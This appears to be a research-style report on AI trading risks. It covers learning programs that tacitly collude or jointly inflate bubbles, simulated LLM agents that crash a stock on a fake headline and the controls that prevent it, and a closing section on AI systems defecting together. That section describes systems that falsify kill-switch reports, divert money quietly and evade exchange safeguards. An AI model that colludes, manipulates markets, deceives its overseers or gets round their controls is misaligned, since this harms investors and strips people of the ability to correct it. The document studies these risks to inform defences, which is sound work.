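Here a (0.01) sets how fast the program learns, and g (0.95) sets how much future profits count. Suppose an order has an estimated value of 200 and earns a profit of 15, and the best estimate for the next situation is 210. The new estimate is 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × (15 + 0.95 × 210), or about 200.1.

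At first the program mostly chooses orders at random, then it increasingly chooses the order with the highest estimate. It receives no information about its rivals and can't send them messages, and its code contains nothing about cooperation.

### Collusion through punishment

The researchers measured profits on a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. With little random trading and many investors who ignore news, the two programs averaged about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than under competition. In the example above, 0.75 means a profit of $17,500 each.

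The programs had learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously when the last price move was moderate. After a large move, which would normally mean someone had traded aggressively, they traded aggressively too.

This works as a punishment even though no program intends one. Early in training, both programs trade aggressively and their profits fall. Occasional random choices then show that holding back pays better after a moderate price move. When both hold back, the next price move is also moderate, so the pattern continues. After a large move, trading aggressively still has the highest estimate.

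In the example, punishment can keep a trader cooperating if it lasts long enough. A gains $2,250 once by stopping cooperation. If both traders then compete for one period, A loses $2,000 of profit, worth $1,900 when future profits count for 5% less each period, so stopping is still profitable. If they compete for two periods, A loses the equivalent of $3,705, which is more than the gain.

Dou and colleagues tested for this by adding an unexpected random order to move the price in markets where trained programs were trading. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's typical order had no effect on what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker reaction in the one after. When the researchers trained programs that couldn't see the last price, the extra profit disappeared. This is strong evidence that the programs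 were using the price to enforce coordination.

The strategy fails if prices reveal too little about what the other program did. This happens when random orders cause most price moves. It also happens when few investors ignore the news, because the market maker then focuses on working out the asset's true value from the orders. Informed traders have to trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know, even when they are competing.

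### Collusion through a shared mistake

In these noisier markets the programs still earned more than competitive profits, but for a different reason. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as the noise traders happen to buy too. The price jumps, the program loses money, and its estimate of the profit from large orders drops sharply. It then rarely places such an order again, so its estimate stays too low. If the noise traders sell instead, the program makes a large profit and raises its estimate. It then repeats the order often enough to correct the error.

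Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and both affect large orders the most. Both programs end up undervaluing aggressive trading, and each gains from the other's mistake. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger.

In markets with many investors who ignore news, more noise from random trading weakens collusion through punishment but strengthens collusion through mistakes. Extra profits are therefore highest when noise is very low or very high. Adding informed traders reduces both forms of collusion.

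### How well this applies to real markets

Holding back becomes harder to sustain as the number of traders grows. With ten informed traders in the example, each would earn about $1,190 if all competed and $3,600 if all held back, but a trader who competed while the others held back would earn $10,890. The punishment would have to last four periods instead of two to make that unprofitable. The simulations also keep the number of traders fixed. In a real market, extra profits would attract other firms, and a newcomer with the same information could take much of the gain by trading aggressively.

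The programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods of training to settle on a strategy. At one period per second of normal US trading hours, that is between three and 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues correctly reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. But a program that learned to cooperate with one set of simulated rivals may not cooperate with the different, changing programs on an exchange.

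Other kinds of AI may behave differently. *Ex Machina*, a working paper on AI and financial stability, simulated investors deciding when to withdraw money from a fund. Q-learning programs coordinated, but language models' beliefs varied more, which weakened their coordination.

There is little evidence from real exchanges either way. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms. He still considers the simulations credible because programs, unlike people, don't change their behavior out of awareness that they are in an experiment. The simulated market may still be unrealistic, however, so the results are good evidence that programs can learn to collude without communicating but don't reliably show how often they do.

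### Programs that plan ahead

The Q-learning programs react to past results. In March, Dou (2026) presented newer work with Goldstein and Ji in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. The programs in this work can also predict how today's trades will affect later opportunities. The market includes trend followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against wrong prices but have limited means.

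Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $50 to $52. Two planning programs buy heavily at the same time and push the price to $53. Trend followers respond to the rise by buying too, which takes the price to $56. The programs sell to them, and the price drops back to $52. If each program bought 100,000 shares at an average of $52 and sold them at $54.50, it made $250,000. A trend follower who bought at $56 lost $4 a share. The same method works in reverse after bad news.

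Creating a bubble together is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once the price is near its peak, each program would do better by selling just before the other. And if one program doesn't join in the early buying, no bubble forms, so there is little profit the other could withhold as punishment. The programs overcame both problems with a more complex price trigger, again without communicating. Goldstein describes the joint selling at the end as a crash-like reversal.

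The programs settled on this strategy when trend following was strong. In a related study by Dou and colleagues, which Aldridge and Krawciw summarise, learning programs either failed to coordinate, which stabilised prices, or rode bubbles together, depending on the market. The bubble strategy also depends on trend followers who keep losing money. Real ones might change their rules or go out of business, and arbitrageurs with more money could sell early enough to keep the bubble small.

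Hall anticipated this kind of program in a 2024 speech and called it "Flo". Flo profits by predicting other traders' orders instead of estimating what assets are worth. It might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, and so make a shock worse when one arrives. On ordinary days nobody would see any sign of this. Hall said then that he was describing a possible future, not something he saw in the market.

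In April 2026 Hall's committee still thought that the financial system wasn't using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, according to Advisor Perspectives' *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That’s Terrifying* (2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned that November that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity.

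### What the law can do without an agreement

Competition law mostly deals with agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and enforcers look for communication or shared intent. EU and UK law also cover looser forms of coordination, but still require some contact or common understanding between firms. If two firms train their programs separately and the programs learn to compete less aggressively, an investigator may find no evidence of agreement, contact or shared intent.

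Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, since the word means a secret agreement and the researchers say that none exists. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning more than they would by competing even though each could gain in the short term by abandoning the pattern at the others' expense. Brown is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, but other investors get worse prices whatever the behaviour is called.

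Market-abuse law may cover more of this conduct. UK and EU rules ban trading that sends misleading signals or pushes a price to an artificial level, and regulators don't always have to prove intent. US authorities generally have to show intent or recklessness. The bubble strategy might break the UK and EU rules, although a firm could argue that its program bought in response to genuine good news. Collusion by holding back is much harder to bring under market-abuse law, because traders have no general duty to trade on everything they know.

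Goldstein suggests that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent. But a rule based on results would be hard to apply, because a regulator can't see what a firm knew or how much it would have traded under competition. Holding back is also normal. For example, the pension fund's execution algorithm does it all day to avoid moving the price.

Testing programs before firms use them looks more practical. Hall proposed running them in simulated markets with other programs and building regulators' rules into their training. A regulator could also use Dou and colleagues' method of pushing the simulated price to see whether the programs respond with a punishment. Hall stressed that managers remain responsible for what their programs do, and that tests should check whether a program values following the rules or only avoids getting caught.

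### How this differs from coordinated defection

In all three cases, the programs trade for the profit their owners want. The funds in 2007 sold to protect themselves, and a colluding program makes its owner richer at other investors' expense. Coordinated defection would be different because the programs would act against their owners' interests.

The Q-learning programs couldn't have done that, because they could only choose among 15 order sizes, not change a risk limit or block a kill switch. Staff could have turned off either program at any time. Hall raised the more worrying possibility that a program like Flo might learn to deceive the people who oversee it. Even if it did so only to protect its profits, the deception would weaken the controls people would need against a defecting program.

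The simulations cast doubt on the assumption that AI systems would have to exchange messages to coordinate a defection. These programs coordinated through the market price, which every trader has to see, so a firm that searched their communications for a plot would have found nothing. However, they coordinated on something simple and learned it over millions of repetitions, whereas systems that planned to defect might get only one attempt.

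## Tests of AI trading agents against existing safeguards

The learning programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations needed millions of trades before they began to act together. Agents built on language models may act together without practice, because they can read the same news and react to it in the same way. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated hundreds of such agents trading one stock and tested which safeguards would limit the damage.

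They first reviewed 15 designs for trading agents from academic papers. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to answer, and the most widely used design, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes per decision. Seven of the teams released their code, and none of it enforces a limit on losses or positions outside the model. These are research prototypes that can't send orders to a broker, and anyone who connected one to a real account would also face the broker's own limits.

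### How three models responded to news

Wang and Saxena described a market to three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and asked each whether to buy, sell or hold. The account always held 300 shares. The descriptions covered three stocks and nine recent price changes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. The shares were either newly bought or already 3% below their purchase price, and there was either no news or a fake report of an investigation into the company. Each model answered all 108 combinations three times.

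DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the fake report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. They nearly always sold the whole position. The models differed much more when they saw only prices. Luna never traded, DeepSeek sold 89% of the time after a 6% fall if the position was already losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall if the shares were new.

The models also received four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold every time on a fake press release from 2000 that had cut the value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. DeepSeek and Gemini usually sold on the Associated Press hoax of 2013 and on a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held in 318 of 324 answers about these two hoaxes, usually because the news needed confirmation.

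Given the original Associated Press message, Gemini mostly chose to hold, and in most of those cases it identified the hoax. After a small change in the wording, it sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently recognised a famous event from its training data, which would not help against a new hoax.

### The simulated market

The simulation covers one hour of trading in a stock worth $100. Ordinary investors buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Each agent manages 300 shares for one customer and makes a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. An agent's chance of selling in a given situation is the rate at which its model sold in that situation in the earlier test. If the model sold in eight of its nine answers, the agent has an 89% chance of selling.

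Wang and Saxena tested three shocks:

- A fake headline reaches nearly all the agents. In a market without agents, it lowers the price by 0.1%.
- A large investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. Without agents, the price falls by 2.6%.
- A larger investor sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. Without agents, the price falls by 9.2%, about as far as the market fell in May 2010.

The second figure follows from the selling rate. Selling 120,000 shares in ten minutes means 200 a second, and the ordinary investors buy that many when the price is 200/80 = $2.50 too low.

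A group of 400 agents also holds 120,000 shares, but after the headline nearly all of them sell within one four-minute cycle. That is about 470 shares a second, so the price has to fall by an average of about $5.80 to attract enough buyers. The lowest price is lower still, probably because each agent sells all its shares in one order and the simulated market becomes less liquid as prices swing. On average the price fell by 9.6%.

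Wang and Saxena count any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash, and the headline could cause one without anyone breaking into an agent. With DeepSeek agents, it did so in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results, and with 400 agents every run crashed with all three models. The price recovered within minutes, but the customers ended up 5.2% worse off than if their agents had kept the shares.

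The DeepSeek agents also made crashes worse when there was no false news. With 400 of them in the market, the price fell 17.3% instead of 9.2%, because they sold as it dropped. When they made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%. Luna's agents did not deepen the fall, since Luna didn't trade on prices alone.

### Why the exchange pause didn't start

Wang and Saxena then added Limit Up-Limit Down, the exchanges' trading pause for single stocks, with the 5% bands used for large companies. The pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline.

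The agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, so the recent average that sets the bands falls along with the price. If the price drops by $2 a minute for four minutes, from $100 to $92, the average over the last five minutes is $96.80 and the lower band is $91.96. The stock has then lost 8% but is still four cents above the band.

The bands blocked the most extreme prices, which reduced the average fall after the headline from 9.6% to 8.2%. In the larger, faster crash, trading paused about twice per run, but the price still fell by 12.9%.

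The simulated rule differs from the real one in ways that could affect whether trading pauses. The real reference price lags slightly behind the average, which would keep the lower band higher during a fall and might trigger some pauses. But the simulated market behaves like a thinly traded stock, and most smaller companies have a 10% band, which would make a pause less likely. The market-wide circuit breaker also wouldn't respond to a fall in one stock.

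Limits on individual orders would probably miss these sales too. Each customer owns the 300 shares and is selling them near the market price, so no single order is unusual.

### Controls outside the model

Three other controls worked much better. An automatic freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A loss limit, paired with a cap on position size, stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A source check prevents an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

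| Control | Fake headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze, loss limit and source check | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

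The source check does nothing when the agents are reacting to prices. It can also fail if a second outlet repeats the false story. When the check missed half of the 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs.

The effect of a loss limit depended heavily on what happened when an agent reached it. Wang and Saxena also tested a stop-loss, which sells the agent's shares after a 3% loss instead of halting the agent. The price then fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and those agents' sales pushed more agents past theirs. At the market's starting depth, each share sold lowers the price by 0.04 cents, so if all 400 agents sold at once, the price would fall by $48. It is therefore an advantage here that a kill switch leaves a firm holding shares it may not want, because a switch that also sold them could cause the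 crash it was meant to prevent.

The automatic freeze sometimes stops trading unnecessarily. In a calm hour, it stopped trading an average of 0.6 times among the 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times among a similar group of Gemini agents. A less sensitive setting reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5.

The simulation also suggests that a freeze is unlikely to trap customers in a stock after genuine bad news. When the stock's true value fell by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their customers did worse than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

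### How far the results apply

Wang and Saxena checked one of their main simplifications by having Luna make live decisions in the simulated market instead of relying on its earlier answers. The headline caused a crash in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, the same as before.

Timing mattered much more. In the main experiment, every agent makes a decision once every four minutes. When agents instead had different intervals, ranging from one to ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders, as an execution algorithm would, prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Real agents probably vary in both ways, so a crash would take more of them than the main results suggest.

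A crash would also take more agents in a deeper market. In a market five times as deep, the headline caused a crash in every run with 1,500 agents. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 AI agent accounts that Robinhood reported by September 2026. But each simulated agent manages $30,000 of the same stock, and many of Robinhood's customers may have given their agents far less money to spread across many companies.

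The simulation also has only one stock and no market makers. Its ordinary investors always buy when the price is too low and never run out of money. They ignore the false headline, although real people might panic too. The experiment is good evidence that a group of agents can cause a crash without breaking any ordinary limit, but we can't use it to estimate how many agents it would take to crash a particular real stock.

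### Do different models act alike?

Using different models might make crashes less severe, but only if the models respond differently to the event in question. In Wang and Saxena's market, an equal mix of the three models reduced the largest crash from 17.3% to 12.8%, because Luna's agents didn't sell in response to prices alone. The mix barely helped against the fake headline, which still caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents.

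Instructions can also make agents more varied. Wang and Saxena told each agent to act for one of five kinds of investor, such as a cautious retiree or a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the headline then caused a crash in only 4% of runs, but with 400 it still caused one in every run. With Luna, the instructions led some agents to follow price trends, which deepened the largest crash from 9.2% to 12.7%.

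Other research also suggests that models from different companies make similar mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors. Ross and colleagues built a simulated market in which AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together. More capable models acted more alike in that market.

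A further study that they cite found that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. Under the usual formula, n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of c are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones, so the result implies a correlation of about 0.68. The crowding model by Meng and Chen assumed a correlation of 0.36, at which ten forecasters would be worth 2.4. If trading models are as similar as these forecasters, crowding could be worse than Meng and Chen's simulations suggest. However, answering forecasting questions is a different task from managing a portfolio.

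An agent's effect on the market depends on its goal as well as its model. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained three kinds of reinforcement-learning agent and tested them in a pilot on hourly cryptocurrency prices. Agents rewarded for following the crowd produced the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while those rewarded for manipulation produced the fewest but longest. Zheng argues for rules that target particular behaviours instead of uniform limits on volatility or trading volume.

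In Project Logos, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements are running similar experiments in simulated markets, where agents built on language models act as portfolio managers. Breeden said in June that the project aimed to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding, where many traders copy one another or react in the same way. The Bank of England had told Parliament in April that it was testing for herding, and rejected a committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

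### What authorities propose

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) treated autonomous AI trading as mostly a future possibility and noted that many markets lacked enough good data to train such systems. It shared Hall's concern that trading models might become too alike, and warned that a model that learned to profit from crises might act to make them more likely. The Bank's main response was to monitor the use of AI more closely, though it said its existing work on risks such as borrowing by investment funds might need to change.

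A year later, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked for specific work on AI agents in payments and markets, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning*. In November 2026 the Bank said recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of interacting agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, but wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The committee also recognises that agents could destabilise markets even if each one does what its owner intended, as in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

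Breeden has suggested exploring a market-wide control, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Breeden also doubts that a person could approve everything an agent does, which makes automatic controls more important.

Such a control could stop everyone or only the AI agents. Stopping everyone is simpler, but Wang and Saxena's results suggest that the trigger would have to be more sensitive than today's price bands, so it would interrupt more ordinary trading. South Korea's sidecar, which restricts only program trading, is a precedent for the narrower approach, but exchanges would need to know which orders came from AI agents. Robinhood's separate accounts for agents would make this easier, though customers of other brokers might connect agents to ordinary accounts.

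Freezing only the agents worked in the simulation because the ordinary investors kept buying while the agents waited. If AI agents had replaced many of the market makers, a freeze would also remove the agents' bids, just as trading firms removed theirs when they paused trading in May 2010. The freeze could do harm once agents supply most of the market's liquidity, even if it works while they are a small part of the market.

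International proposals have concentrated on how individual firms manage AI. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries, consulted in June on practices for adopting AI responsibly. According to Business Quarter, there are 12, in areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. These could help a firm find a faulty agent, but even if every firm tested its agent thoroughly, the agents could all sell in response to the same headline.

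Wang and Saxena report that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the SEC 13 questions in June 2026 about herding and correlated decisions by AI agents at brokers. The questions show that concern has spread beyond central banks. Wang and Saxena also cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of the US banks surveyed had no kill switches for their AI models or no procedures for reporting failures. Those models do many jobs besides trading, so the figure doesn't show how many trading agents lack a kill switch.

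The most far-reaching proposal, from the economist Markus Brunnermeier, is to divide markets in a way that preserves a human fallback. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to understand the agents or check what they are trying to achieve. Dividing a market would address the weakest part of reversal power, which is people's ability to run a market without the machines, but it would also divide the market's liquidity. If most investors preferred the cheaper automated part, the human part might have few buyers when everyone suddenly needed it.

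## Whether the safeguards would hold if AI systems defected together

The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation crashed the market while trying to serve their customers. In a coordinated defection, AI systems would instead work together against their operators. Nobody has seen this happen in a financial market. Writers on AI safety have made the case for worrying about it, but they were mostly concerned with society as a whole and mention trading only as an example or as a way for AI systems to raise money.

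### The argument for coordinated defection

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes AI training as a search through a huge number of possible programs that keeps the ones that perform well. A program that pursues influence for its own sake could be among those kept, because performing well makes people rely on it. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doesn't know how often such programs would arise, but finds it very plausible that training would produce them by default. But he adds that training changes a program gradually, so the program may end up with roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to fake them.

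Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to behave well as long as people could recover from losing them. Their incentives change once society depends on AI so heavily that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". He thinks this point would probably come when society is already under strain from a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems stop behaving as intended, which makes the crisis worse and causes more systems to fail.

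If this is right, the power to reverse AI systems' actions can deter a defection as well as limit the damage. Suppose an AI system values its present position at 10, a successful defection at 100 and being shut down after a failed one at 0. Defecting is worth more on average only if the chance of success is above 10%. Safeguards that cut the chance from 20% to 5% would prevent the attempt, so nobody would see them stop one. But the system's good behaviour would then be weak evidence of how it would behave if the safeguards were weaker. Christiano adds that if people deal well with small failures, they may get no medium-sized failure to warn them before a large one.

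In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky considers whether AI systems could defeat humanity, leaving aside why they would attack. He imagines AI that can do anything a person can do from a remote computer. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. If these copies worked together, their numbers would give them the advantage even without being cleverer than people.

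Karnofsky thinks unplugging the servers might not stop the AI systems, because they could hide what they were doing or find human allies to rent other servers for them. He argues that having AI spread among rival companies and governments wouldn't help if systems with different owners cooperated. There would probably be warning signs, but he compares the systems to rebels who avoid hopeless attacks and then rise up quickly when they see a chance to win together.

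Karnofsky's argument assumes that the systems want to defeat people and can coordinate. Even a large number of skilled AI workers wouldn't automatically have access to a clearing house. But the argument does show why unplugging one group of computers might not end a defection that had already spread.

### The 2010 crash as a precedent

Several writers on AI risk cite the flash crash of May 2010. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retells it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Grossi's review of the book, also titled *Superintelligence* (2016), describes Bostrom's view that an algorithm keeps following its instructions however absurd the result looks to people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control, because the market had become dependent on fast trading programs over years before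 it collapsed in minutes.

The crash supports the claim that programs can together cause damage nobody planned. It is much weaker evidence about defection, because Wang and Saxena describe it as a cascade in which the participants behaved correctly given the information they had. The pause just before the recovery was automatic, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the market dropped until human intervention restored stability. People had written the rule for the pause in advance, and a simple program applied it to much faster trading programs.

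*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) goes further and suggests that AI agents might cause such instability strategically, but it gives no example of an agent doing so.

Chin also discusses Chile's military coup of September 1973, which more closely resembles coordinated defection. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% to 44% only six months earlier, but this gave him little power to stop the armed forces from turning against the government. The coup shows that legal authority offers little protection when the people who are supposed to enforce it defect together. Everyone involved was human, so it can't show whether AI systems would attempt anything similar.

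### Three cases

How well the market's safeguards would hold depends on which systems defect. The trading systems defect in all three cases in the table, and the second and third cases each add more defecting systems.

| Safeguard | Only trading systems defect | Systems that write, run and monitor the controls also defect | Other sectors also defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's kill switch | Works once someone uses it | May fail, or report success falsely | May fail |
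| A broker's limits | Cap each client's trading but not the total | May no longer apply | May no longer apply |
| An exchange halt | Works if prices move fast enough | Staff may have to stop trading by hand | Staff may struggle to reach one another |
| Cancelling trades | Works until settlement | Requires a record that people can trust | Also requires working banks and courts |
| Closing the market | Works, but reopening may be hard | Works, but reopening requires trusted software | May happen anyway, with little outside help |

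### When only the trading systems defect

Suppose trading programs at 200 firms start selling at once to do damage, while people still control every limit and switch. If each firm's broker lets it sell $100 million of shares, the programs can sell $20 billion together, almost five times what the fund company sold in 2010. No broker's limit caps that total. However, prices would fall fast enough to set off trading pauses and perhaps a market-wide halt, which would give staff time to switch the programs off. Officials could then cancel some of the trades. Losses might be very large, but the safeguards would probably hold, because the selling would look to the exchange much like the crashes the safeguards were built for.

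A more careful group might keep price changes too small to trigger a halt. The market-wide circuit breaker measures each day's fall separately, so an index could lose 1% a day for 20 trading days, or 18% in total, without setting it off.

But it is expensive to hold prices below what other investors think shares are worth, because those investors keep buying. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a program that wanted to keep a $100 stock at $99 would have to sell 80 shares a second. Over a normal trading day that comes to 1.9 million shares, worth $185 million. A broker's limit of $50 million would stop the program after an hour and three quarters, even though the price never came near a band. Several defecting firms could take turns, but they would have to keep paying as long as they held the price down, and they would pay much more in a deeper market. If investors followed trends instead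 of buying cheap shares, a slow decline would be easier to cause.

AI systems could also divert money without disrupting market prices. If a program sells $50 shares for one cent less than it could have got, it gives the buyer 0.02% of their value. A firm that sells $10 billion of shares a day would lose $2 million a day if this happened on every sale, or $500 million over a year of 250 trading days. Price bands wouldn't block these trades, and officials couldn't cancel them as clear errors.

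To protect against this kind of theft, people outside the trading desk have to compare the firm's prices with those other firms got. The comparison is slow, but it doesn't depend on reacting in microseconds. Two Sigma's employees noticed the altered models in a similar way, by looking at what the models produced. Quiet theft also fits Karnofsky's scenario better than a crash does, because he expects AI systems to raise money partly by trading, which would give them a reason to keep the market open and trusted.

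### When market makers stay away

The market makers' programs could do serious harm simply by not bidding. The safeguards block orders, pause trading or undo trades, but none of them can force a program to bid. Exchanges can penalise firms that break a duty to quote, but in 2010 some firms met that duty with bids of a penny a share.

If every market maker's program withdrew, a trading pause would end in an auction with few bids. Trading could still resume, but investors who had to sell would lose heavily, as the pension fund in the first section would if the order book had no market makers.

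Exchanges could respond by holding one or two auctions a day instead of trading continuously. People have time to choose a price for an afternoon auction, but they can't keep up with quotes that change many times a second. If one trader can prepare bids and offers for ten companies, a firm needs 50 traders to cover the 500 largest. The market would be inconvenient and have wider gaps between prices, but pension funds could still raise cash.

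Firms could also go back to fixed-rule programs, since a market can use computers without using AI. Working out what each broker owes takes a computer, but the arithmetic is simple, and the software that does it has no goals of its own. An AI system would have to alter such software to make it part of a defection.

### When the controls defect too

AI systems that write or maintain the controls could defeat them. Christiano calls attempts to detect and suppress influence-seeking systems "immune systems", and argues that they work only if whoever runs them understands more than those systems do. If AI becomes more sophisticated than people, the immune systems will have to use AI too, and that AI may also seek influence. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he adds that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it well, but that this work is likely to be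 automated.

Suppose a bank uses AI systems to write the software for its order limits, watch for alerts and investigate anything odd. If those systems defected together, a trader could press the kill switch and see a screen that shows no orders left when some are still active. Staff at Knight Capital and Citigroup missed accurate warnings, but here the information would be false, so watching the screen more closely wouldn't help.

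The exchange could still see orders arriving from the bank and cut the bank off. This works if the exchange's systems are sound. If the bank and the exchange rely on the same AI system, the exchange's check may fail for the same reason as the bank's.

Cancelling trades would become harder for a similar reason. A broker, an exchange, a clearing house and a custodian all keep records of a trade, so if one record differs from the other three, it is probably wrong. But if the same AI system maintains those three, the one that differs may be the only accurate record.

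Staff could still close the market by disconnecting the machines, which no software can prevent if people control the building and the power supply. Reopening it safely would be harder, because they would need a copy of the software from before any defecting system could have changed it. If AI has written an exchange's code for three years, that copy is three years old and lacks all the repairs and rule changes made since. Human programmers would have to add them back or check the newer code line by line.

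They could make this easier by keeping the essential software small. A program that matches orders, applies limits and records who owns what is much shorter than all the software an exchange runs, so people have a realistic chance of checking it. They would need to do most of this work, and practise using the program, before anything went wrong.

### When other sectors defect

Recovery in finance has usually depended on outside help. The Federal Reserve could lend to banks in September 2001 because most banks and payment systems still worked. If AI systems in electricity, communications and payments defected along with those in finance, exchanges would probably have to close whether or not anyone ordered it. Firms would then struggle to get the loans and send the messages they need to get through a closure.

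*The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that a much worse version of the 2010 crash could affect several domains at once. Christiano suggests that in such a crash, military leaders might give an order, find that the automated systems under them ignore it, and then discover that their emergency response depends on the same systems. An order to halt trading could fail in the same way, since it too works only if the systems it passes through obey it.

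Links between sectors could grow without any defection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that AI could spread the kind of feedback loops seen in fast trading to many other markets. In its example, customers let AI agents choose their insurance or energy supplier. A small price cut by one company could cause a huge number of agents to switch, and the company's response could make them all switch again. Such correlated behaviour would leave more sectors exposed to the same failures.

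Market safeguards can do little in this third case. They might preserve a record of who owned what, which would be valuable later, but restoring power and communications would matter far more than reopening a stock exchange.

### Why independence matters

The five safeguards in the table form layers, and people hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose each layer fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is

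0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. Now suppose there is also a common cause, such as a defecting AI system that maintains all five layers, and that it occurs with probability c. When it is absent, each layer fails independently with probability q. The chance that all five fail is then

c + (1 − c) × q⁵.

If c is one in 20, the result is at least one in 20, however good the layers are otherwise. That is 5,000 times one in 100,000. The table shows the results when each layer's overall failure rate stays at one in ten, which makes q about 0.053.

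| Layers | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Two | 1 in 100 | 1 in 19 |
| Five | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Five, and a sixth with the same weakness | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Five, and a sixth that the common cause can't affect | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 |

Testing one layer at a time wouldn't reveal the difference, because each layer fails one time in ten in both columns. With the common cause, adding a sixth layer that shares the weakness barely reduces the risk, while adding one that doesn't share it cuts the risk by 90%. That layer could be as simple as a member of staff who can unplug a cable.

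Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for making AI safe. Ten methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together. They compared seven real methods and tentatively concluded that many share weaknesses. They recommend that researchers often favour a method that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable.

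A common cause of defection is plausible in finance because firms may build their agents on the same few models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that a handful of advanced models could make decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. Two banks with separate staff and computers might then run their trading agents, risk monitors and AI software engineers on the same model.

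The figures of one in 10 and one in 20 are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Past accidents can help estimate how often an order limit or an alert fails by itself, but not how likely a coordinated defection is, because none has ever happened in a market. A defecting system might also act when the safeguards are weakest, so a layer that fails one time in 10 by accident could fail more often during a defection.

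### Reasons to expect markets to survive

Stock markets have several features that would help people against defecting AI systems. Orders can reach an exchange only through a small number of gateways, which belong to brokers and the exchange. The AI systems Karnofsky describes could keep running if they found servers that nobody could unplug, but an exchange that had disconnected them wouldn't match their orders.

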